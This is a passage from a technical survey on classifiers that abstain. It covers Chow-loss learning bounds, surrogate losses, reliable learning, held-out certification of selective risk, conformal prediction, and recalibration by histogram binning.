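Wiener and El-Yaniv reduce the strategy to two minimizations, so it does not require a search through infinitely many kept classifiers. For a test input x, the first minimization finds the classifier in the class with the lowest training error. The second finds the lowest training error among classifiers that give x the opposite label from the first classifier's. The difference between the two errors is called the disbelief index. If it is more than s, every kept classifier gives x the same label, and the strategy outputs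 that label.

For linear classifiers in the realizable case, minimizing training error is easy, with or without a forced label. With noise, even approximating the minimum within an arbitrarily small factor is NP-hard, and Wiener and El-Yaniv report that the forced-label version cannot be approximated efficiently at all. These are worst-case results, and efficient methods exist for some distributions, such as uniform inputs on a sphere. That distribution, however, is among the worst for coverage unless the separating plane must pass through the centre.

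In their experiments, Wiener and El-Yaniv replaced the exact minimizations with support vector machines, which fit a linear classifier by minimizing a convex substitute for the error count. On six medical data sets, with 100 training examples each, they ranked test inputs by the approximate disbelief index and abstained first on those with the lowest index. This gave lower error than the usual ranking by distance from the boundary on five of the data sets, and no detectable difference on the sixth. On the Pima diabetes data, error under the new ranking fell to zero as coverage fell, whereas error under the usual ranking never fell below 8 per cent.

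These results support using the disbelief index to order inputs, but they don't test the theorem. With 100 examples, the slack s exceeds 1 for every class of classifiers, so the exact strategy would not rule out any classifier.

### Fast rates under the Chow loss

A learner that only wants a low Chow loss doesn't have to match f* input by input. For this goal, Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy prove a bound that needs neither the Bernstein condition nor a disagreement coefficient. For a penalty d below 1/2 and any distribution, their algorithm has, with probability at least 1−δ, a Chow loss of at most

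R(f*) + C (D log(m/D) + log(1/δ)) / ((1/2 − d) m),

where C is a universal constant. The excess shrinks almost as fast as 1/m. A learner that must answer every input can only guarantee an excess of order √(D/m) in general, and for some classes that exclude the truth no such learner beats 1/√m even with noise-free labels. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy credit this lower bound to Kääriäinen and to Ben-David and Urner.

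Two classifiers are enough to show where the improvement comes from. Suppose f and g have nearly the same training error and disagree on a share v of inputs. With two labels, exactly one of them is right on each of these inputs, which therefore add v/2 to their average error rate. Abstaining on these inputs instead adds dv to the Chow loss. The rule that answers only where f and g agree therefore has a Chow loss equal to the average of their error rates minus (1/2 − d)v.

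The sample may have misled the learner about f and g, but only to a limited extent. Only the disputed inputs bear on the comparison, so the difference between the two training errors has a standard deviation of at most about √(v/m). The average error of two near-best classifiers then exceeds R(f*) by at most about c√(v/m), for some constant c, if f and g are the most different pair still in the running. The excess Chow loss of the abstaining rule is at most about

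c√(v/m) − (1/2 − d)v.

As v grows, the gain from abstaining increases in proportion to v, while the noise increases only as the square root of v. The expression is largest at v = c²/(4(1/2 − d)²m), where it equals c²/(4(1/2 − d)m). With c = 1, 10,000 examples and d = 0.4, this maximum is 0.00025, whereas a learner that had to choose between two classifiers that disagree everywhere could lose about 0.01. Even at d = 0.49, where abstaining incurs only slightly less loss than a coin flip, the maximum is 0.0025.

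The full algorithm splits the training data in half. It uses the first half to find f̂ and a set of near-best classifiers, allowing less slack for classifiers that agree more with f̂. Each classifier in the set is paired with f̂ to form a rule that answers only where the two agree. The algorithm uses the second half to select the rule with the lowest Chow loss. Pairing f̂ with itself gives a rule that never abstains, so the algorithm abstains only if a rule that abstains does better on the second half. For abstention penalties below 1/4, it selects as if the penalty were 1/4.

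This theorem also has a weak benchmark. It compares the Chow loss with R(f*), the error rate of the best classifier that always answers, and Chow's rule can do much better. In the three-group example with d = 0.2, always answering 1 has a Chow loss of 0.215, while Chow's rule has 0.125. Abstaining on every input has a loss of 0.2, which already satisfies the theorem without any learning. The bound is informative when R(f*) is well below d. It then also limits abstentions, because the abstention rate is at most the Chow loss divided by d. If R(f*) is 0.02 and d is 0.4, the classifier abstains on at most about 5 per cent of inputs once the excess is small.

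Replacing every abstention with a coin flip gives a classifier as accurate as the usual bound for f̂ guarantees, up to a logarithmic factor, so the option to abstain sacrifices little accuracy even if the user ends up not wanting it. If the Bernstein condition holds with β = 1, the abstention rate is at most of order B²D log(m/D)/m. This shrinks much faster than the 1/√m rate of the pointwise-competitive strategy, because only two classifiers have to agree instead of all the near-best ones. The tradeoff is that the answers may differ from those of f*.

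Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy also study when a learner can recover the fast rate without abstaining. If any two classifiers in the class disagree on at most K inputs, and η stays a fixed distance from 1/2, the learner can use a further batch of examples to label the disputed inputs by majority vote. If K is infinite, the lower bound above rules out a fast rate that holds for every input distribution. Most familiar classes, including thresholds on the number line, have infinite K.

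Like the strategy of Wiener and El-Yaniv, this algorithm needs the exact minimizer of training error, so the same computational hardness applies.

### Losses that a computer can minimize

Practical training methods avoid counting errors and minimize a surrogate, a loss with a shape that makes minimization easier. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option Using a Hinge Loss*, gave one for the Chow loss. The model outputs a score, positive for label 1 and negative for label 0. Let z be the size of the score, with a minus sign if the score points to the wrong label. The surrogate loss is

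- 0 if z is at least 1;
- 1 − z if z is between 0 and 1;
- 1 − az if z is negative, where a = (1−d)/d.

The classifier answers when the score is farther from 0 than a cut-off such as 1/2, and abstains otherwise. The constant a gives errors a larger penalty than abstentions. When d = 0.2, a is 4, so the loss is four times as steep on the wrong side of zero as on the right side.

At an input with a given η, a score of 1 has an average surrogate loss of (1−η)/d, a score of −1 has η/d, and a score of 0 has 1. These are the Chow losses of answering 1, answering 0 and abstaining, each divided by d. The average surrogate loss is linear between neighbouring scores and doesn't fall as the score moves above 1 or below −1, so one of the three scores is always optimal, and it matches the choice made by Chow's rule. The same calculation shows that, with a cut-off of 1/2, an imperfect score's Chow loss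 exceeds that of Chow's rule by at most 2d times the amount by which its surrogate loss exceeds the minimum.

This consistency bound guarantees that if training drives the surrogate loss to its minimum over all possible scores, the Chow loss reaches its minimum too. The benchmark is Chow's rule itself, which is stronger than R(f*). Convergence is faster under the assumption that few inputs have η close to d or 1−d, where answering and abstaining have the same expected loss. *On Reject and Refine Options in Multicategory Classification* (2017) extends this assumption to more than two labels and uses it to obtain faster rates for the surrogate loss.

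Even when the consistency bound holds, the score with the lowest surrogate loss in a limited class can give a poor classifier. Let the score be wx, where the learner chooses only the number w. Suppose that 99 per cent of inputs have x = 1 and label 1, and the rest have x = 100 and label 0. With w = 1 the classifier answers 1 everywhere and has a Chow loss of 0.01. But at x = 100 the score is 100 units on the wrong side of zero, and with d = 0.2 the surrogate loss there is 401, so these rare inputs dominate the average. The surrogate loss is lowest at w = 0, where the classifier abstains on every input and has a Chow loss of 0.2. The consistency bound is too loose to be useful here, because the surrogate loss is 1 at w = 0 and its minimum over all possible scores is 0.

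A single score can also be the wrong form for the abstention decision. In *Learning with Rejection*, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016) train two functions, one to choose the label and another to decide whether to answer. Suppose that labels are coin flips for x below 0.3, always 0 between 0.3 and 0.6, and always 1 above 0.6. A linear score abstains on a band around its zero point, so it can't abstain below 0.3 and still label the other two intervals correctly. A second linear function with its zero at 0.3 can handle the abstention, leaving the first to choose the label. Cortes and colleagues give convex surrogates for such pairs, with consistency results of the same kind.

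In later work on abstention with several labels, Mao, Mohri and Zhong prove bounds that compare the learner with the best model in its class instead of the best possible score. Their bounds contain an additional term, the minimizability gap, which is the lowest average loss that a single model in the class can achieve minus the average loss from choosing the best model separately at each input. In the example with the score wx, choosing w = 1 for the first kind of input and a small negative w for the second would make the surrogate loss 0 on both. The best single w gives an average loss of 1, so the gap is 1 and the bound allows the bad outcome. The bound becomes informative when the class is rich enough for the gap to vanish. It still assumes that training comes close to the lowest surrogate loss, which it does not establish for neural networks, whose training problem is not convex.

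### Reliable agnostic learning

Another way to weaken the zero-error promise is to treat false positives (answering 1 when the label is 0) separately from false negatives (answering 0 when the label is 1). *Reliable Agnostic Learning* (Kalai, Kanade and Mansour, 2009) begins with the example of spam filters, where losing a genuine email is much worse than letting some spam through. Its positive-reliable learner must have a false positive rate of at most ε and a false negative rate within ε of the lowest achieved by any classifier in the class that has no false positives.

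They show how to build such a learner from any agnostic learner, meaning one that comes close to the best error rate in the class. The construction tampers with the labels. It keeps each label 1 with probability 1/2 + ε/4 and otherwise changes it to 0, while every label 0 stays as it is. Answering 1 on an input that was really labelled 1 is then right only slightly more than half the time, so it improves on an answer of 0 by just ε/2. Answering 1 on an input labelled 0 costs a full error. Up to a constant, the error rate under the new labels is

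false positive rate + (ε/2) × false negative rate.

An agnostic learner that minimizes this to within ε²/2 meets both requirements. By symmetry, tampering with the 0 labels gives a negative-reliable learner, which almost never answers 0 when the label is 1.

To obtain an abstaining classifier, Kalai and colleagues train one classifier that rarely makes false positives and another that rarely makes false negatives, then answer where the two agree and abstain where they differ. The combined classifier wrongly outputs 1 only when the first makes a false positive, and wrongly outputs 0 only when the second makes a false negative, so it errs on at most a share ε of inputs. The share it answers correctly is within ε of the best achieved by any pair from the class in which one classifier has no false positives and the other has no false negatives.

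The error ε is a share of all inputs, including those on which the classifier abstains. With ε = 0.01 and a coverage of 0.02, the bound allows half of the answers to be wrong.

The benchmark can also be too weak to require any predictions. If every input has a 5 per cent chance of a flipped label, the only classifier with no false positives is "always 0" and the only one with no false negatives is "always 1". These disagree on every input, so the guarantee allows the learner to abstain on every input. This happens in the three-group example. The guarantee is meaningful when the noise is confined to part of the input space, such as a strip between two clean regions.

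The reduction also needs a lot of data. For ε = 0.01 in the combined classifier, each agnostic learner must come within about 0.000003 of the best error rate, which at the usual √(D/m) rate takes on the order of 10¹¹ examples even when the VC dimension D is small. A learner that instead picks the classifier with the fewest false negatives among those with no false positives on the sample needs only about D/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, but finding that classifier may be computationally infeasible.

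*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) argues that reliable learning is computationally harder than learning with perfect labels and easier than agnostic learning, assuming that two well-known learning problems are as hard as they appear. One sign that it is harder than learning with perfect labels is that conjunctions, such as "feature 3 and not feature 8", are easy to learn from perfect labels, but learning them in a model very close to reliable learning would also solve the long-open problem of learning arbitrary ORs of conjunctions. For practical use, the paper suggests simpler ways to avoid false positives, such as giving negative examples a high weight in training.

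Kalai and colleagues also allow for noise everywhere by letting the user set tolerated rates of false positives and false negatives. For pairs of linear classifiers and inputs uniform over a ball, they give an algorithm that stays within ε of both rates and of the best achievable accuracy. It uses linear programming to fit two polynomials of degree about 1/ε². For a fixed ε, the running time is polynomial in the number of features, but with ten features and ε = 0.1, a polynomial of degree 100 has about 5 × 10¹³ coefficients.

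### A separate error cap for each class

Tolerated rates measured as shares of all inputs give little protection to a rare label. In the three-group example, Chow's rule with d = 0.2 answers 1 on the safest group and has a selective risk of 5 per cent. But only 21.5 per cent of inputs have label 0, and the rule wrongly answers 1 on 11.6 per cent of them.

*Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) caps the error within each class. The learner may answer 1 on at most a fraction α₀ of the inputs with label 0, and 0 on at most a fraction α₁ of those with label 1. It picks two regions from the hypothesis class, one containing nearly all inputs with label 0 and the other nearly all inputs with label 1. It abstains where the regions overlap and tries to make the overlap as small as possible.

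With both caps at 5 per cent, the best solution in the three-group example answers 1 on 43 per cent of the safest group, which uses up the allowance for label 0. It then uses the allowance for label 1 to answer 0 on 39 per cent of the group with η = 0.5, where any answer is as likely to be wrong as right. Coverage is 0.29 and selective risk is 17 per cent. Both classes have the protection the user asked for, but minimizing abstentions under these caps favors guessing whenever some allowance is left over.

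Kalan and colleagues determine how much data the problem requires. Their learner minimizes the overlap on the training sample while allowing errors to exceed each cap by a small slack. With high probability, its abstention rate exceeds the best in the class by at most a constant times √(D log(m)/m), and its error rate on each label exceeds the cap by at most a similar amount, computed from the number of examples with that label. They also prove that no learner can do better than order √(D/m) for every distribution. In the hard case, inputs come in pairs, with one input slightly more typical of label 0 and the other of label 1. A learner that knew which was which could meet both caps without abstaining, but a learner with too little data to tell must abstain on many of the pairs. Abstention therefore doesn't give the fast 1/m rate here, although it does under the Chow loss, where abstaining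 on a disputed input incurs a fixed loss smaller than that of guessing.

A deterministic learner needs some slack in the caps. Kalan and colleagues construct a case in which the best pair of regions never abstains, but any pair with errors strictly below both caps abstains on every input, even if the learner knows the distribution. Randomization removes the need for slack. Suppose the learned region for a class may have error α + ε′, where α is the cap and ε′ is the slack. The learner uses this region with probability α/(α + ε′) and otherwise replaces it with the whole input space, which has no error for that class, so the average error is at most α. With a cap of 5 per cent and a slack of 1 point, the learner replaces the region one time in six, and in those cases the classifier never gives the other label. The cap holds only on average over this random choice, so a user who draws once and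 keeps the result may have a classifier that exceeds it.

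## What can held-out labelled examples certify about any uncertainty score?

The guarantees in the last two sections depend on how the learner works. They assume a fixed hypothesis class, and with noisy labels some of them need minimizations that nobody knows how to do efficiently. A user can instead train a classifier by any method, then test it on labelled examples not used in training. This test can bound the selective risk without any assumption about the classifier.

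### Counting errors

Any score that ranks inputs by how far to trust the classifier on them, such as the highest probability it assigns to any label, can be turned into a rule for abstaining. We fix a threshold, and the rule answers inputs that score at or above it and abstains on the rest. We then run the rule on the held-out examples and count the errors among those it answers.

If the held-out examples are independent draws from the distribution that will supply future inputs, each answered example is wrong with the same probability, namely the selective risk, and independently of the others. The number of errors k among n answered examples therefore has a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the error rate b at which k or fewer errors would have probability exactly δ:

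Σ (n choose j) bʲ (1−b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summing over j from 0 to k.

The true selective risk exceeds b only if the held-out sample contains unusually few errors, which happens with probability at most δ over the draw of that sample.

With 500 answered examples, no errors and δ = 0.05, the upper bound b on the error rate satisfies (1−b)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so b is 0.6 per cent. With 10 errors, the observed error rate is 2 per cent and the bound is 3.4 per cent. Only answered examples count, so a rule with coverage 0.25 needs about 2,000 labelled examples to get 500 answered ones.

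These bounds are far tighter than the agnostic ones above, where 10,000 examples still left a slack of 33 percentage points for lines in the plane. The agnostic bounds had to hold for every classifier in the class at once, because the learner used the same data to choose among them. Here the rule is fixed before testing, so the bound only has to hold for that rule. It holds for any score, even one from a random number generator, but it assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, which is often false after deployment.

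### Choosing the threshold

Users rarely know the right threshold in advance, but trying many on the held-out data and keeping the best breaks the guarantee. Suppose the score is useless and the selective risk is slightly above 0.6 per cent at every threshold. A threshold at which the model answers 500 held-out inputs passes as "at most 0.6 per cent" if there are no errors, one at which it answers 790 passes with at most one error, and so on. Each threshold has a 5 per cent chance of passing wrongly. But a user who checks every threshold with up to 1,500 answers, and keeps any that passes, has an 11 per cent chance of a false certificate. This chance rises to 100 per cent with unlimited examples and thresholds.

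The simplest fix is a union bound. If the user tries N thresholds and tests each at level δ/N, the chance that any of the N bounds fails is at most δ. With 100 thresholds, 500 answers without an error then certify an error rate of at most 1.5 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for a single threshold.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses a binary search to test fewer thresholds. Its algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), starts near the middle of the ranked examples and moves to a lower threshold if the bound is below the target risk and to a higher one otherwise. With 5,000 examples it tests only 13 thresholds, so it divides δ by 13, and 500 answers without an error certify a risk of at most 1.1 per cent. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses the same algorithm to decide when to trust a molecular structure inferred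 from a mass spectrum.

However, the proof has a gap. A union bound over 13 thresholds requires the user to fix all 13 beforehand, but in this search each threshold depends on the errors at the previous one. Dividing δ by 5,000, the number of thresholds the search could visit, would close the gap but raise the bound in this example to 2.3 per cent.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on a neural network that classifies small photographs from CIFAR-10. With a target risk of 1 per cent, the resulting rule answered 79 per cent of fresh test images and got 0.92 per cent of those wrong. They report a certified bound of 0.99 per cent at 99.9 per cent confidence, which doesn't seem to follow from their formula. Their figures imply about 31 errors among 3,900 answered examples. The Clopper–Pearson bound for that count is already 1.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and about 1.5 per cent at the level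 SGR prescribes.

Testing thresholds in a fixed order avoids dividing δ at all. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each threshold as a hypothesis to reject, namely that its selective risk exceeds the cap. For a cap on selective risk, rejecting the hypothesis at level δ amounts to finding a Clopper–Pearson bound at or below the cap. The procedure is:

1. List the thresholds in an order chosen without looking at the held-out data, usually from the strictest to the most lenient.
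2. Test the first one at the full level δ.
3. If it passes, certify it and test the next. At the first failure, stop.

The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if it certifies the first bad one on the list. The true distribution and the order of the list determine which threshold that is, regardless of the held-out data, so the fixed-threshold bound applies and the chance of certifying it is at most δ. In the example with the useless score, the first threshold on the list is bad, and the chance of a false certificate is back to 5 per cent.

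The order in which thresholds are tested affects how much the procedure can certify. With a cap of 2 per cent and δ = 0.05, a threshold at which the model answers fewer than 149 held-out examples fails even with no errors, so the procedure ends immediately if it starts with a threshold that strict. At 500 answers the test allows 4 errors, and at 2,000 it allows 29, so the permitted error rate rises from 0.8 to 1.45 per cent. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting from several points on the list and splitting δ among them when the best starting point is unclear. In their experiments, testing in order certified much more than the union bound did, while a bound that holds at all thresholds at once performed poorly.

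Once several thresholds have passed, the user may choose among them by any criterion, including one computed on the same data, because the guarantee covers all of them together. The method also handles several caps at once by requiring a setting to pass the test for each cap. A user could certify separate error caps for the two labels, which Kalan and colleagues aimed for in training.

### A bad score costs coverage

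None of these certificates requires a good score. In the three-group example, with η = 0.95 (half of the inputs), 0.7 and 0.5, suppose the classifier predicts 1 in every group and the user wants a selective risk of at most 10 per cent. If the score ranks the groups correctly, the available thresholds have selective risks of 5, 14.4 and 21.5 per cent. At the strictest threshold, the classifier answers about 500 of 1,000 held-out examples and makes about 25 errors. The resulting upper bound on selective risk is 6.9 per cent, so this threshold passes, with coverage of 0.5.

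Now suppose the score ranks the 0.7 group first and the 0.95 group second. The three thresholds then have selective risks of 30, 14.4 and 21.5 per cent. None meets the cap, so the procedure will almost certainly certify none of them. In that case the user gets no false assurance but also gets no answers, even though half of the inputs are safe to answer.

If a score ranks examples correctly, getting the probabilities wrong does not reduce coverage, because the three thresholds and the certificate stay the same. Recalibrating a score by stretching or squeezing its scale does not change the ranking, so it cannot recover coverage lost to a wrong ranking. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) likewise splits the distance from ideal abstention into several sources, including ranking error, which simple recalibration cannot remove.

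Two reasonable-looking scores can perform very differently. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two on the same network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. One score was the network's largest output, and the other measured how much the output varied when parts of the network were switched off at random. At a coverage of 0.6, the selective risk was 10 per cent with the first score and more than 20 per cent with the second. A user with a 10 per cent risk cap could get a valid certificate with either score, but would have to abstain much more often with the second.

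### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to build prediction sets instead of certifying single answers. In split conformal prediction, the common version, the user trains a model on part of the data and uses the held-out part to calibrate a score s(x, y). The score measures how badly label y fits input x, for example 1 minus the model's probability for y.

1. Compute the score of the true label for each of the n held-out examples.
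2. Let q be the k-th smallest of these scores, where k is (1−α)(n+1) rounded up.
3. For a new input x, output every label y with s(x, y) at most q.

The guarantee follows from symmetry. If the n held-out examples and the new example, with its true but unknown label, are exchangeable, the new example's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n+1 scores. It is therefore among the k smallest with probability at least k/(n+1), which is at least 1−α. Ties can only raise this probability. Whenever the score is among the k smallest, the set contains the true label. With 99 held-out examples and α = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest score. With fewer than 19 examples at the same α, k exceeds n, and the set has to include every label.

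The argument does not depend on the quality of the model. A forecaster that always assigns label 1 its base rate of 0.785 also gives valid sets, but at α = 0.05 they contain both labels for every input.

This guarantee holds only on average over held-out samples, so it has the weakness described in the first section. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, shows that for independent examples split conformal prediction largely avoids the problem without any change to the method. With probability at least 1−δ over the held-out sample, the sets miss the true label on at most a share

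α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

of inputs. For α = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and n = 999 this is 8.9 per cent, and the exact binomial version of the bound gives about 6.2 per cent. Vovk notes how closely the exact version resembles the bound for a fixed classifier. Both invert the same binomial formula, except that the first uses roughly the number of errors expected at level α and the second uses the number observed.

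### Abstaining unless the set has one label

A rule that treats single-label prediction sets as answers and two-label sets as abstentions does not guarantee a selective risk of at most α.

The guarantee limits misses to a share α of all inputs. With two labels, a set that contains both never misses, so all the misses fall on the one-label sets and the empty ones. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derive the resulting error rate for a version of conformal prediction whose miss probability is exactly α:

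selective risk = (α − share of empty sets) / (share of one-label sets).

In general, the selective risk can be as high as α divided by the share of one-label sets. If α = 0.05 and half of the sets have one label, up to 10 per cent of the answers may be wrong. The same bound holds with more than two labels, because wrong one-label sets are still only some of the misses.

The three-group example comes close to this limit. With the true η as the model, α = 0.12 and a large held-out sample, the method outputs the single label 1 for the first two groups and both labels for the third. The sets miss 11.5 per cent of labels overall, which is within the guarantee. But only 80 per cent of inputs get an answer, so the selective risk is 14.4 per cent, which is above α and just below the 15 per cent limit.

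Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues say that earlier papers on this rule used incorrect or only approximately correct formulas. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) says that conformal prediction cannot guarantee accuracy on one-label sets at all, and recommends selective classification instead. That is right if it means a guarantee at a level the user picks in advance. The error rate on one-label sets is still at most α divided by the share of inputs that get one-label sets, and unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate that share. But the user cannot simply set the share. In one experiment by Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, on predicting whether chemicals biodegrade, no choice of α gave more than about 40 per cent one-label sets.

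Lowering α makes misses rarer, but more sets then contain both labels, so the bound may not fall in proportion. Raising the share of one-label sets at a fixed α does lower the bound, from 10 per cent at a share of 0.5 to 6.25 per cent at 0.8. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a score designed to raise this share, which it trades off against the average set size.

Representing abstentions by empty sets doesn't solve the problem. *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) points out that an empty set counts as a miss, so the conformal constraint would cap the combined rate of errors and abstentions. With α = 0.05, a classifier could abstain on at most 5 per cent of inputs, and only if it made no errors on the rest.

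### Conformal risk control

The symmetry argument extends from missed labels to other losses. Suppose that a setting λ makes the output more cautious as it rises, and that each example's loss lies between 0 and 1 and never increases with λ. Conformal risk control picks the smallest λ at which

(total loss on the n held-out examples + 1)/(n+1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 assigns the new example the worst possible loss. If the data are exchangeable, the average loss on the new example is then at most α, again averaged over both the held-out sample and the new example. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that this is split conformal prediction when the loss is 1 if a set misses the true label and 0 otherwise.

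For an abstaining classifier, the loss can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention. Raising the score threshold never increases this loss. With 999 held-out examples and α = 0.05, the method picks the lowest threshold that gives at most 49 wrong answers on those examples. Like the guarantee of Kalai and colleagues, this caps wrong answers as a share of all inputs, so the selective risk may again be 10 per cent at a coverage of 0.5.

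Selective risk doesn't fit the theorem, because a higher threshold can increase it. With the badly ordered score above, moving from the second threshold to the strictest raises the risk from 14.4 to 30 per cent. The theorem has to exclude losses that can rise with λ, because *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that their average can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value.

One remedy is to replace the loss at each λ with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but gives useful results only if the original loss was already close to falling steadily. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that stability is enough for the guarantee, meaning that the chosen λ stays stable when one example joins the sample. A steadily falling loss provides this stability. Learn then Test needs neither a steadily falling loss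 nor stability, so it caps selective risk more directly. However, it requires independent examples, while conformal risk control needs only exchangeable ones.

### Why no certificate covers each input

All these guarantees average over inputs. The first section gave a limit on per-input guarantees for numerical outcomes, and Vovk proves a version for classification, building on an argument by Lei and Wasserman. Suppose a method's sets contain the true label with probability at least 1−α at every input, for every distribution. Then at almost every input that doesn't recur, the set contains each possible label with probability at least 1−α.

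The proof compares two distributions that produce nearly the same training samples. Suppose the method leaves out some label y with probability clearly above α throughout a region of inputs. Choose a part of this region so small that the training sample will almost certainly contain no inputs from it. Then change the distribution only inside this part, so that the label there is always y. Training samples barely change, so the method still leaves out y there with probability above α. Since y is now the true label, the method breaks its guarantee.

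With two labels and α = 0.05, each label must be in the set at least 95 per cent of the time, so both are in it at least 90 per cent of the time. This is the same figure as when η is 0.5 everywhere, so a method with a per-input guarantee has to treat every distribution as if the labels were coin flips. The same argument applies to abstaining classifiers. If the probability of a wrong answer must be at most α on every input, the classifier can give each of the two answers with probability at most α, so it answers at most 10 per cent of the time.

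The consistent selective strategy avoids this limit because the realizable assumption restricts how the distribution can change. The same trick still works for the class of all intervals, whose members can differ from the truth on only a tiny region. Assuming that η varies smoothly also avoids the limit, and Barber and colleagues note that the guarantee can then hold asymptotically.

### Guarantees for chosen groups

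A weaker guarantee is possible for groups of inputs that the user names in advance. If the groups don't overlap, Vovk computes a separate cut-off q for each one, using only the held-out examples in that group. The symmetry argument then applies within each group. The groups may also depend on the label. The method then compares a candidate label y only with held-out examples whose true label is y.

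Vovk tested a separate cut-off for each label on a collection of 4,601 emails, with 999 held out for calibration and α = 0.05. Ordinary split conformal prediction missed the true label for 3.6 per cent of genuine emails and 9.1 per cent of spam, averaged over eight random splits of the data. With separate cut-offs, the figures were 5.1 and 5.2 per cent, and the share of prediction sets containing both labels rose from 0.4 to 1.2 per cent.

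An input may belong to several groups at once, such as "under 25" and "diabetic". Barber and colleagues compute a slightly conservative cut-off for each group that is common enough in the held-out data, and give each input the largest cut-off among its groups. The guarantee holds for any collection of groups, but the prediction sets are close to the smallest that this construction allows only if the collection's VC dimension is well below δn/(log n)², where δ is now the smallest group share that the guarantee covers. With 10,000 held-out examples and groups of at least a tenth of the population, this quantity is about 12. The collection of all balls in feature space has a VC dimension one more than the number of features, so groups of similar patients meet this condition only when a few features define similarity.

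Groups can also be defined without sharp boundaries. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes work that weights inputs by a chosen function and requires the inclusion rate to be right on average under that weighting. A weight of 1 inside a group and 0 outside gives the group guarantee, and a weight that decreases with distance from a typical patient gives a local one.

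The error counts from the start of this section can be refined in the same way, by computing a Clopper–Pearson bound within each group and dividing δ by the number of groups. Getting an equally tight bound for every group takes much more data. For 500 answered examples with no errors, the bound on overall selective risk was 0.6 per cent. If those examples fall evenly into ten groups, each group has only 50, and its bound is 10 per cent.

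## When can calibration be proved?

The certificates in the last section use a score only to rank inputs. A user who wants to act on a stated probability of 0.8, for instance by applying Chow's rule, needs a guarantee that the probability is calibrated. Held-out examples can provide this guarantee for any model, as long as many inputs share each stated probability.

### Histogram binning

Histogram binning replaces the model's score with an observed frequency.

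1. Divide the range of scores into B intervals, called bins.
2. Sort the held-out examples into the bins by their scores.
3. For a new input, state the share of held-out examples in its bin that have label 1.

Suppose that the user fixes the bins in advance and that each receives N = n/B of the n held-out examples. The labels in a bin are then independent draws with the same probability of being 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the observed share misses this probability by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Adding this up over the B bins, setting the total equal to δ and solving for ε gives

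ε = √(ln(2B/δ)/(2n/B)).

With n = 10,000, B = 10 and δ = 0.05, each bin has 1,000 examples, and all ten stated probabilities are within 0.055 of the true frequencies in at least 95 per cent of draws of the held-out sample. The bound holds for any model. If the score is useless, the stated probability in every bin will be close to the base rate.

Using 100 bins instead of ten raises the bound from 0.055 to 0.20, because each bin then has only 100 examples. Lowering ε to 0.01 with ten bins takes about 300,000 examples. Gupta and colleagues use a different inequality, which is tighter for bins where most labels agree. For a bin of 1,000 examples, it gives 0.044 instead of 0.055 when 95 per cent of the labels are 1, but 0.076 when the labels are evenly split.

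Some equal-width bins can be almost empty, so users often choose edges that put about the same number of examples in each bin. The derivation above then fails because the examples used to choose the edges are no longer independent draws from bins fixed beforehand. The problem is worst if the edges also depend on the labels. Among 10,000 coin-flip labels, there will usually be a run of about a dozen 1s, and a bin containing only that run would have an observed frequency of 1 even though the true probability is 0.5.

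The correction is to split the held-out data, using one part to set the bin edges and the other to compute the frequencies. Gupta and colleagues show that the first part can stay small as the second grows. The first part locates the edges only roughly, so the bins will not hold exactly equal numbers of examples. With 10,000 examples in the second part and ten bins, their theorem guarantees that the smallest bin has at least 327 examples, with probability 0.95. Using 327 in place of 1,000 raises the bound to 0.096. A user can count the examples in each bin, however, and will usually find more than 327.

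Collecting labels until the bound is small enough also invalidates it. Gupta and colleagues give a version that holds at every sample size at once. They describe the resulting increase in the bound as small because the extra factor grows extremely slowly, but the constants are large enough to make the bound 0.19 for an evenly split bin of 1,000 examples.

### Why temperature scaling has no such guarantee

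Many practitioners recalibrate with a smooth curve instead of bins. Temperature scaling divides a neural network's log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), by a number fitted on held-out data, and Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the score. Both maps are one-to-one, so different scores always give different stated probabilities.

Gupta and colleagues prove that no one-to-one recalibration method can be calibrated for every model and every distribution, even as the amount of held-out data grows without limit. If the stated probability must be within ε of the true frequency with probability 0.95, then by their bound ε must be at least 0.225, however many examples the method uses.

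The argument compares two distributions in which scores vary continuously, so no two examples share a score. In the first, every label is a coin flip. In the second, each score has a fixed label, but the labels switch between 0 and 1 so finely along the scale that a sample looks just like coin flips. The true frequency at each score then equals the label, so an interval that contains the frequency also contains the label. A method that cannot distinguish the two distributions must therefore give intervals that usually contain the label under the first distribution too. Because that label is a coin flip, most intervals must contain both 0 and 1. But a calibrated one-to-one forecaster would supply short intervals, from ε below its stated probability to ε above it.

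The theorem rules out a proof that temperature scaling is calibrated in this strict sense for all distributions, though the method may still work well on a particular data set. The theorem covers only one-to-one maps, but Gupta and colleagues conjecture that it extends to every parametric method with continuous output.

The theorem does not rule out binning, because many inputs share each stated probability, so evidence about that probability accumulates. But the forecasts no longer distinguish between inputs in the same bin. In the three-group example, merging the η = 0.7 and η = 0.5 groups in one bin produces the forecast of 0.62 from the first section, which is too coarse for some abstention penalties. Isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function to the labels, also merges neighbouring scores, so the theorem does not rule it out either.

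### Measuring the distance from calibration

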